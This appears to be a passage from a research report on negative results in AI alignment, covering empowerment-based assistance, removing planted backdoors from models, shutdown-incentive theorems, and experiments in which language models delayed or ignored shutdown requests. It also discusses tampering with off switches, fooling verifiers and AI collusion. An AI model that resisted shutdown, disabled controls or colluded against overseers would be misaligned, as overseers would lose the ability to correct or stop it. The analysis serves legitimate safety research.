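| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 | 55%, 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 90%, 4.35 | 50%, 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100%, 5.24 | 100%, 4.8 |
| Increases an approximation of empowerment | 99%, 8.79 | 100%, 6.71 |
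| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 | 100%, 1.91 |

Goal inference worked best when the assistant had a short list of candidate goals that included the right one. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes pushed a block onto the goal. The simulated person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so both stayed stuck. The empowerment assistant avoided this but was slower, because it also cleared routes the person didn't need. Du and colleagues suggest combining the methods, since an assistant that detected the stalemate could switch to empowerment and move the block.

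Calculating empowerment exactly takes too long in larger environments, so the approximation in the table simulates many possible futures and measures how widely their end points vary. Du and colleagues used it in a study where people played a video game about landing a spacecraft with three thrusters. The assistant learned to keep the craft stable, and players succeeded more often than without the empowerment term.

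*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) replaces these simulations with learned representations of states and actions. The assistant earns more reward the more the person's action shifts the states that follow away from what the assistant's own action would lead one to expect. It learns these representations from experience and keeps updating them as it learns to help.

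Empowerment-based assistance did not come from the theorem on power-seeking. Turner and colleagues first released their paper in December 2019, six months before Du and colleagues released theirs, but the empowerment measure is much older, and other researchers had already used it to design helpful agents. Turner and colleagues cite Du and colleagues among the evidence that increasing a person's empowerment produces helpful behaviour, and observe that reducing it produces hostile behaviour. The assistant and the theorem both rely on the fact that having options is useful for many goals, but the assistant needs none of the proof, which pairs up reward functions.

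### Whose power, and who wants it

People do not always want more options. Someone who hands a friend their car keys before a party wants fewer, and an assistant that kept returning the keys would not be helping. In Du and colleagues' grid, empowerment is highest in the centre and lowest in the corners, so the goal of sitting in a corner scores low on the measure. A small weight c reduces this problem but also makes the assistant less useful to everyone else.

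*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant trained to help one user can take control away from a bystander. The bystander's actions would lead to many different future states without the assistant, but all lead to the same one when it is present. This can easily happen in a world of blocks and corridors, because a block that the assistant pushes out of the user's way may end up in the bystander's.

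Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, instead propose that general-purpose AI systems base their decisions on the long-term power of humans as a whole. The system uses a model of the world, including how people behave in it, to estimate how its actions would change that power. Its maximisation is "soft" because it favours better actions without always choosing the best one. Heitzig and Potham analysed typical situations and trained a system in a grid world. They conclude that such systems might be safer than ones that maximise an ordinary reward, and still very useful. They expect these systems to accept correction and to ask for confirmation before making irreversible changes.

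Heitzig and Potham also list less welcome effects. The system might manipulate what people believe, shift power from some people to others, or refuse to be paused or destroyed. They argue it is unclear whether these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power overall.

That defence is weak because it assumes that the measure of overall power is right, which a person who lost power would dispute. It also assumes that the system's model of the world is right. Heitzig and Potham warn that faulty training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model, leading to "wishful thinking". A refusal to be paused is what we would expect from the reasoning behind the power-seeking theorem. An AI system that is switched off can't increase anyone's power, so it has a reason to stay on even if its goal is to increase human power rather than its own. Heitzig and Potham call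 for tests with real people in large, safety-critical environments.

### Removing a fault without finding it

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the supplier of a machine-learning model can plant some kinds of fault that no efficient test can detect. For example, a tax authority might buy a model to decide which tax returns need a closer look. The model would do well on a random sample of returns but might give the wrong answer on a few that the supplier cares about.

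In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show that the buyer can sometimes remove such faults without detecting them. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The method relies on the random self-reducibility of discrete logarithms, which means that an algorithm for random instances can be used to solve every instance. Cryptographers use this property to argue about how hard a problem is. Here, the buyer already has a model that is right on most random inputs, so the same reduction gives right answers on every input, including those the supplier chose.

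Suppose a program should multiply any number from 0 to 99 by 7 and keep the remainder modulo 100, but it is wrong on ten inputs, and 37 is one of them. The buyer doesn't know which inputs are wrong, or even that the multiplier is 7. To find the answer for 37:

1. Pick a random number u from 0 to 99, such as 20.
2. Ask the program about u and about 37 − u, modulo 100. For 20 and 17, it returns 40 and 19.
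3. Add the results, which gives 59. This is correct, since 7 × 37 = 259.
4. Repeat with new values of u, and take the most common answer.

Each question, taken on its own, is a uniformly random input, so the program gets it wrong 10 percent of the time. Both answers are therefore right at least 80 percent of the time, and repeating the process makes a wrong final answer very unlikely. The supplier can choose the faulty inputs but cannot predict which questions the buyer will ask.

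Randomized smoothing, an existing defence, also queries the model several times and combines the answers, but it uses inputs close to the one in question. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a supplier could corrupt the model's answers throughout that neighbourhood without noticeably affecting its average accuracy.

The buyer needs a definition of successful cleaning that doesn't depend on knowing the truth. Goldwasser and colleagues require the cleaned model to be accurate on average and to behave almost exactly like a model from a source the supplier had no influence over. The cleaned model may still make mistakes, but the supplier can't choose them. Cleaning must also take fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the buyer could just train a new one. The buyer can check the suspect model's average accuracy with a modest random sample, and never needs to look inside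 the model.

This is the clearest case of deliberate reuse among the three. Goldwasser and colleagues reuse the reduction from work of the 1980s and early 1990s on cryptography and self-correcting programs, not the proof that some faults are undetectable. That theorem remains true, and their method avoids it by not trying to detect faults. They describe the link between hidden faults and random self-reducibility as their main conceptual message. Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan were also among the four researchers who proved the undetectability theorem in 2022.

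### The functions it works for

The method requires a pattern in the true answers that connects the answer for each input to the answers for random inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works for three kinds of pattern, assuming the inputs are uniformly distributed.

The simplest case is a linear function of n numbers, such as a price that depends on a weighted sum of features. Splitting an input into two random parts no longer works, because one part may fall outside the allowed range. The buyer instead picks two random points on a straight line through the input, queries the model at both, and extrapolates to the input. Suppose the points are 4 and 5 units from the input, on the same side, and the model returns 18 and 20. The value rises by 2 per unit, so at the input it should be 18 − 4 × 2 = 10.

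Each of these points must be uniformly distributed on its own. In high dimensions, nearly all the volume of a ball is close to its surface, so the second point cannot simply be chosen uniformly at random from the line. Small errors can also grow by a factor proportional to the number of dimensions. If the model had returned 18.1 instead of 18, the answer would be 10.5, which is five times as far off. Taking the median of many attempts protects against points where the model is badly wrong, but the supplier can still shift the answer within the remaining margin. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this influence with a second method, which uses some fresh data and prevents the supplier from pushing the average answer up or down. This method requires any noise in the true answers to be harmless.

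The number of questions the basic method needs doesn't depend on n, while learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to n. The method works in much the same way for polynomials of degree d, except that the buyer needs d + 1 points on the line and errors can grow by a factor on the order of (nd²)^d, which quickly becomes very large.

The third pattern concerns yes-or-no inputs. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends on whether an odd number of certain inputs are "yes". The method works if each parity in the sum has either a substantial weight or none. Suppose that all the non-zero weights are at least 0.3 in size, and that the suspect model's average squared error is at most 0.0025. Then:

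1. No weight in the suspect model can differ from the true one by more than 0.1. Parities that belong in the sum have a weight of at least 0.2 in the model, and the others have at most 0.1.
2. A known algorithm questions the model and lists the parities with large weights. With a cut-off between 0.1 and 0.2, the list is right whatever the supplier did.
3. The buyer estimates the weights on this list from fresh data, without using the model.

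The supplier can influence only the list, and the accuracy requirement removes that influence. This pattern applies to small decision trees, which reach an answer through a short series of yes-or-no questions. For trees whose depth is the logarithm of the number of inputs, cleaning a model takes polynomial time, while researchers conjecture that learning even some simpler functions from random examples takes longer.

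No method of this kind can work for every function. If the true answers follow no pattern, the model's answers on other inputs give no information about the input in question, and querying the model is no better than collecting new data. Nobody has shown that the tasks people give to large neural networks have a suitable pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

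The accuracy requirement is also strict. For a decision tree of depth 5 with 32 yes-or-no inputs, the weights can be as small as 1/16, and the guarantee then applies only if the suspect model is wrong on at most about one input in 37,000. In Goldwasser and colleagues' tax authority example, the model is wrong on one return in ten.

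## Assessing alignment's other negative results

Five other negative results in alignment theory concern shutting AI systems down, verifying them, inferring what people want, combining many people's wishes, and reaching agreement. Nobody appears to have built a tool from any of their proofs. The verdicts here are this report's own, based on the six conditions that separated FairBot from the knapsack system.

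### A motive to tamper with the off switch

The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when people press a button, doesn't try to influence whether they press it, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies an agent that maximises expected utility. The agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Its utility comes from its normal task unless they press the button, in which case it gets a fixed payoff c for shutting down.

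Soares and colleagues prove that if c is low enough, the agent will give up a little of its normal utility, when it can, to make a press less likely. They also prove that if c is high enough, the agent will give up some normal utility to make a press more likely.

For example, suppose the agent's work is worth 100 and the programmers press the button with probability 0.2. Disabling the button takes time, which lowers the value of the work to 95. The agent can also press the button itself. Its expected utilities are:

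| Payoff for shutdown (c) | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Press it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 95 | 0 | disable |
| 50 | 90 | 95 | 50 | disable |
| 90 | 98 | 95 | 90 | leave alone |
| 120 | 104 | 95 | 120 | press |

The motive comes from one line of the proof. Let v be the value of the work, χ the cost of tampering, p the usual chance of a press, and δ the amount by which tampering lowers that chance. Compared with leaving the button alone, the agent gains

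δ(v − χ − c) − (1 − p)χ.

The first term is the chance that tampering makes a difference, multiplied by the gap between working and shutting down. The second is what the agent loses by tampering when nobody would have pressed the button anyway. In the example, the gain is 0.2 × (95 − c) − 0.8 × 5, or 15 − 0.2c, so the agent disables the button whenever c is below 75.

If disabling the button reduced the agent's payoff by only 1, the agent would do it whenever c was below 95. As that reduction approaches zero, the only safe value of c is exactly 100. An agent that gets better at tampering can therefore gain a motive to disable the button even if its goals stay the same.

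### Turning the motive into a test

A designer could use this formula to check a proposed utility function. For each action that changes the chance of a press, the designer would calculate the agent's gain, then flag the design if any gain is positive. Since tampering may become easier, a stricter test would flag any design in which the agent expects different utility with a press than without one.

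Soares and colleagues examine a design that passes even the stricter test, Stuart Armstrong's method of utility indifference. It adjusts the utility of shutdown after each possible first action so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not the programmers press the button. The agent will then not sacrifice any utility to change the chance of a press.

But the agent can still misbehave by arranging for its shutdown button to be pressed. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can watch the toss or build a small arm that presses the button on tails. If it watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so its expected utility given no press is 10. The adjustment raises the payoff for shutdown to match, so the agent expects 10 either way the coin lands and builds the arm.

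The test misses this because it measures how often the button is pressed, while the arm changes when it is pressed. The designer could catch it by calculating the agent's expected normal utility twice, first given that the button isn't pressed and then with the coin's ordinary odds. Watching gives 5 both times, but building the arm gives 10 and then 5. Soares and colleagues don't propose this check, although they suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix the underlying problem.

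Neither check would detect a third failure. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery, and it can save a moment by leaving out the code that stops the machines when someone presses the shutdown button. Under utility indifference, it leaves the code out, however dangerous the machines would be after a shutdown. The agent has no motive to influence the button in this case, but it also places no value on keeping the machines under control, so a design can pass the test and still be unsafe.

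The test would be most useful for designs that are claimed to have removed the motive. For example, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) constructs a safety layer to counteract an agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) already includes a similar requirement, that blocking a shutdown always be a dominated choice when the human wants the shutdown.

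### Agents without a utility function

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) extends the result to agents whose preferences need not come from a utility function. Its first theorem has six conditions. The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available, and its preferences are transitive. It thinks at least one step ahead. Given two prospects, it wants a higher chance of the one it prefers, and it doesn't mind shifting probability between prospects it is indifferent between. It cares about the results of tampering with the shutdown button, but not about the tampering itself. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen without a press of the button, it will reliably try to prevent one, and if it prefers what it expects after a press, it will try to cause one.

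The proof uses the same step without the numbers, because tampering moves probability towards the outcome the agent prefers. A tester would only have to find out whether the agent prefers a longer or a shorter life.

Thornley's second theorem suggests that ordinary agents would fail this test almost everywhere. One example is an agent that discovers facts and always prefers discovering more facts to fewer in the same amount of time. If it can discover between 0 and 5 facts in a short life and between 0 and 5 in a long one, there are 36 pairs to compare. If its preferences are transitive and complete (for any two prospects, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them), it can lack a preference in at most 6 pairs, so it has a reason to influence the button in at least 30. According to his third theorem, a patient agent will accept less utility now to influence the button later.

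Thornley uses the theorems to look for a way around the impossibility, and he considers dropping the completeness premise. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, have trained agents in small grid worlds to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent has no reason to extend or shorten its life, so it would pass the test.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this safety greatly reduces how much good these agents do, because they choose at random between a short life and a long one even when they could do far more good in the long one. If such an agent could collect 1 coin in a short life and 100 in a long one, it would collect 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent would collect 100.

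Thorstad also argues that the first theorem leaves out what happens when a person asks the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something unpleasant off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent can also learn something about the world from a request. Suppose a request convinces an agent that continuing has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe worth −1,000. Work that was worth 100 now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, and the agent prefers to shut down even if c is zero.

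A tester should therefore calculate the gap again after a request, using the agent's updated beliefs. But it helps only if the agent takes the request as evidence about something it cares about. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent whose goal is to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It might listen carefully to find out which drugs satisfy people most, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

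### What experiments on shutdown measure

Trained language models don't have a utility function that anyone can read, so testers have to rely on the models' behaviour. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the recent experiments described here, inserted shutdown requests into recorded coding sessions and asked seven models to respond. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply 0.8 percent of the time on software repairs, 3.6 percent on command-line tasks and 1.4 percent in sessions recorded from real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 percent on the command-line tasks.

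Some of these failures seem to come from the motive in the theorems. Kimi K3 verified one shutdown request but still postponed the shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". DeepSeek V4 Pro ignored 1.6 percent of requests near the start of a software repair and 6.1 percent near the end.

Other negative results have a different cause. Qwen's rate on the command-line tasks fell from 21.6 percent near the start to 2.9 percent near the end, mostly because it described fewer requests as suspicious. But suspicion can be the right response. The researchers also hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results and gave the models no way to verify them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 requests, while Qwen stopped for none.

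Models may also misread their instructions. Thorstad discusses an earlier experiment in which three leading models kept working past a shutdown warning 88 to 95 percent of the time. A follow-up by another group found that telling models exactly how to allow the shutdown eliminated the resistance.

An experiment based on the formula could separate these causes. Researchers would hold the instructions fixed and vary the value of the unfinished work, the penalty for interfering with a shutdown and the chance that interference succeeds. If a model has the motive, it should interfere more when the work is worth more and less when the penalty is higher. A model that has only misunderstood its instructions has no reason to follow this pattern. Biyani and colleagues varied the wording and timing of the request but not these quantities, and they measured whether models stopped, not whether the models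 tampered with anything.

The shutdown theorems are the most promising of the five results. Their central step already works as a test for designs with an explicit utility function, though passing it does not prove that a design is safe. It is unknown whether the test can detect a motive in a trained model, but an experiment could determine this.

### Programs that no verifier can judge

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) proves that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether running it will harm humans. The proof turns any program T into one that runs T and then does something harmful. Assuming T itself is harmless, the new program causes harm if and only if T halts. A perfect harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

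They infer that no algorithm can contain a superintelligent machine either. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out that the proof covers only the case of arbitrary programs. A container could also prevent harm without deciding in advance which programs are harmful, for example by refusing to run any program.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that nobody can verify every possible AI system, and recommend building systems that are guaranteed to halt. They assume a judge, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. A filter can then run the judge on each output and replace anything unacceptable with a harmless default. This works for any model that halts, although somebody still has to write the judge, and an agent that runs a model in a loop needs a counter that eventually stops the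 loop.

Melo and colleagues claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, but this also requires that there be finitely many inputs, so that you could in principle check them all. The claim is false if inputs can be arbitrarily long. For example, a program could receive a number n, run another program T for n steps, and give an unacceptable output if T has halted by then. This program always halts, but deciding whether it is acceptable on every input means deciding whether T ever halts.

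The reusable part is the program that Melo and colleagues use to explain the theorem. It runs the verifier on its own text and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts, much as Turing's program D does. The same construction defeats any program claimed to be a universal verifier. It fails if the verifier may answer "don't know", or if the verifier needs more computation than the programs it checks have available, because they then cannot run it.

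An honest verifier would use one of these exceptions anyway, and trained models don't normally contain a copy of the program that checks them. The recipe is also at least as useful for fooling a verifier as for testing one. I would not expect much from a tool built on it. The undecidability also restricts the overseer, when a useful tool would restrict the AI. An overseer can be unpredictable to an AI without any theorem by inspecting it at random times.

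### Preferences and rationality

The ambiguity about rewards in the previous section remains even when an observer knows how a person turns goals into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped the assumption that the observer knows this. A chess player who gives away a queen may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose.

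They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. Many combinations produce the same behaviour. The person could be perfectly rational and value exactly what they do, or perfectly irrational and hate exactly what they do. Their planner could also ignore rewards, in which case they could want anything.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each of the three odd explanations adds only a few symbols to that description, so all three are close to the simplest possible. A realistic account of human goals and biases would probably be longer.

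The key step turns one explanation into another with almost no added complexity. In particular, you can reverse the sign of every reward and use a planner that treats each reward function as the original planner would treat its opposite. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour stays the same.

Researchers can quickly check any method meant to learn preferences from behaviour by reversing its answer in this way and asking which of the method's assumptions rules out the reversed version. If none does, the data cannot support the answer. If one does, such as an assumption that people usually choose what they like, researchers have to justify that assumption separately.

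The check is worth having because it takes almost no effort and applies to every method that uses behaviour alone, but it can only reveal that an assumption is missing, not supply one. The theorem is of little use for protecting privacy from advertisers. They can't learn what you want from your behaviour alone, but they don't need to if they can predict what you will buy.

### Combining people's feedback

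Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score responses, and the language model learns to produce responses that score highly. People disagree, so the reward model has to combine their preferences.

Mishra applies Arrow's theorem to this process in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023). With three or more responses, any rule for ranking them must either give one person all the power or break another of Arrow's conditions. The paper also applies Amartya Sen's theorem that a rule that accepts all combinations of preferences and respects unanimity can protect the individual rights of at most one person.

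Suppose five people rank three responses. Three of them rank A above B above C, and the other two rank B above C above A. If each person compares every pair once, B wins 7 comparisons, A wins 6 and C wins 2. The standard reward model, Bradley-Terry, would score B highest, because it orders responses by their number of wins when everyone compares every pair equally often. Yet three of the five people prefer A to B, and without C, A would have scored higher than B. A Borda count behaves the same way, and *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) mentions earlier work which found that RLHF implicitly optimises one.

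One proof of Arrow's theorem finds the person with all the power by elimination. Call a group decisive if the collective ranking follows it whenever its members agree. Everyone together is decisive. Now split a decisive group in two and hold this election:

- The first part of the group ranks X above Y above Z.
- The second part ranks Y above Z above X.
- Everyone else ranks Z above X above Y.

The whole group prefers Y to Z, so the collective ranking puts Y above Z. If it also puts X above Z, it follows the first part's preference over everyone else's. If not, it must put Y above X, which only the second part wants. Under Arrow's conditions, one of the two parts is therefore decisive on its own, and repeating the split eventually leaves one decisive person.

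Given a voting rule that someone claims is fair, this procedure identifies a supposed dictator. If a tester can find an election in which the result goes against that person's preference, following the proof leads to a specific election or pair of elections in which the rule breaks one of Arrow's conditions. The procedure is a counterexample generator like the one for parity circuits.

Developers already know that their reward models break one of the conditions, so another proof would be less useful than finding more cases like the one above, in which adding a response changes which of two others scores higher. An auditor could use these cases to find out how far a model's values depend on which responses people happened to compare, but a developer who wanted a particular result could also use them to choose which responses people compare.

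Researchers have so far mostly looked for ways around Arrow's theorem. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the theorem led to a huge literature on weaker conditions. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) show that the Bradley–Terry model and broad generalisations of it fail basic requirements for combining preferences. They add that the linear structure of their problem greatly restricts the available rules. This work seems more likely to improve reward models than an auditing tool would.

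### The cost of agreement

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Nayebi treats alignment as a conversation in which people and AI systems must reach approximate agreement on a list of objectives with high probability. He proves that in some cases, the amount of information they must exchange grows with both the number of objectives and the number of participants, even if the participants are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

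A simple case shows how counting leads to such a bound. Suppose a person assigns a value between 0 and 1 to some outcome, and a machine has to learn it to within 0.01. Each estimate covers a range of at most 0.02, so the machine needs at least 50 estimates to choose from. Distinguishing 50 possibilities takes at least six yes-or-no answers. For 1,000 unrelated outcomes, the person has to give at least 5,644 answers, which takes almost 16 hours at ten seconds each.

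This could become a planning tool. A developer who intended to collect 2,000 yes-or-no answers from each person would know that they could not determine 1,000 unrelated values this precisely. The weakness is that the bound assumes the values are unrelated. If someone dislikes one kind of cruelty, you can guess their view of another, and a language model trained on a great deal of text about people already captures many such connections. The bound for a real set of values could therefore be far lower.

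The bound might also be useful against AI systems that are trying to collude. An overseer could restrict the messages between them to fewer bits than they need to agree on a plan. But colluding systems may only have to agree on one bit, such as whether to report each other, and copies of the same model could agree without exchanging any. The bound is better suited to planning feedback, where an overestimate wastes people's time but doesn't help an opponent.

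Another response is to ask people to agree on less. Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction and shutdown, as a more "universally neutral" target than all of human value.

Against all six conditions, the five results compare as follows:

| Condition | Shutdown | Verification | Preferences | Combining feedback | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the theorem | Yes, the gap that creates the motive | Yes, the program that contradicts its verifier | Yes, the double reversal | Yes, splitting decisive groups | Yes, counting possible messages |
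| Usable step | Yes, a formula | Yes, a counterexample | Yes, a rival explanation | Yes, a counterexample | Yes, a minimum amount of feedback |
| Right party limited, or claim made true | Not needed for a test of designs | No, the overseer | No, anyone trying to help | No, anyone trying to be fair | Only if it could prevent collusion |
| Holds on real instances | Unknown for trained models | Rarely | Yes, if behaviour is the only evidence | Yes, for rules that produce rankings | Unclear, because values are related |
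| Affordable | Yes for designs, more costly for trained models | Only if the program can run its verifier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No equal help to an opponent | Mostly, though developers could train models to pass | No | Yes | No | Yes, for planning feedback |

### Is the search worthwhile?

One view is that negative results are valuable mainly because they save researchers from attempting the impossible. Thornley's case for his theorems is close to this. Anyone who wants an agent that leaves the button alone must make it violate at least one of his conditions, so researchers can examine the conditions one at a time. Evidence for this view includes the agents that Cullen and colleagues trained, the literature on weaker versions of Arrow's conditions, and the advice to build systems that halt. All of these came from dropping a premise, without needing any step from the proof.

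The opposing view is that lemmas are the most reliable thing a young field produces, because a correct lemma stays correct when opinions about AI change. The best evidence for this view comes from outside alignment. The proof that FairBot cooperates uses Löb's theorem, the natural-proofs barrier led to a learning algorithm, and unobfuscatable functions led to a new kind of zero-knowledge proof. The evidence from alignment itself is weaker. The method for cleaning faulty models borrowed its central step from cryptography, and reward shaping and empowerment-based assistance did not come from the negative results that resemble them. Successes are also easier to find than failures, since few people publish papers about lemmas that turned out to have no other use.

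Thorstad's objections are a problem for both views. A shutdown theorem can be mathematically correct even if its premises don't describe real AI systems. In that case, the theorem may lead researchers to burdensome solutions for a problem they don't have, and a test built from the same proof could flag motives that real systems lack.

The two sides disagree less about what to do next than this suggests. Finding the step in the shutdown proof takes a few lines of algebra, as does finding the coin example that defeats the simplest version of the test, so it makes sense to spend an afternoon on this kind of search whenever someone publishes a new negative result. Spending months on a tool is harder to justify without evidence that the step applies to real systems. For the shutdown theorems, that evidence would have to come from an experiment that varies what a model can gain by tampering.
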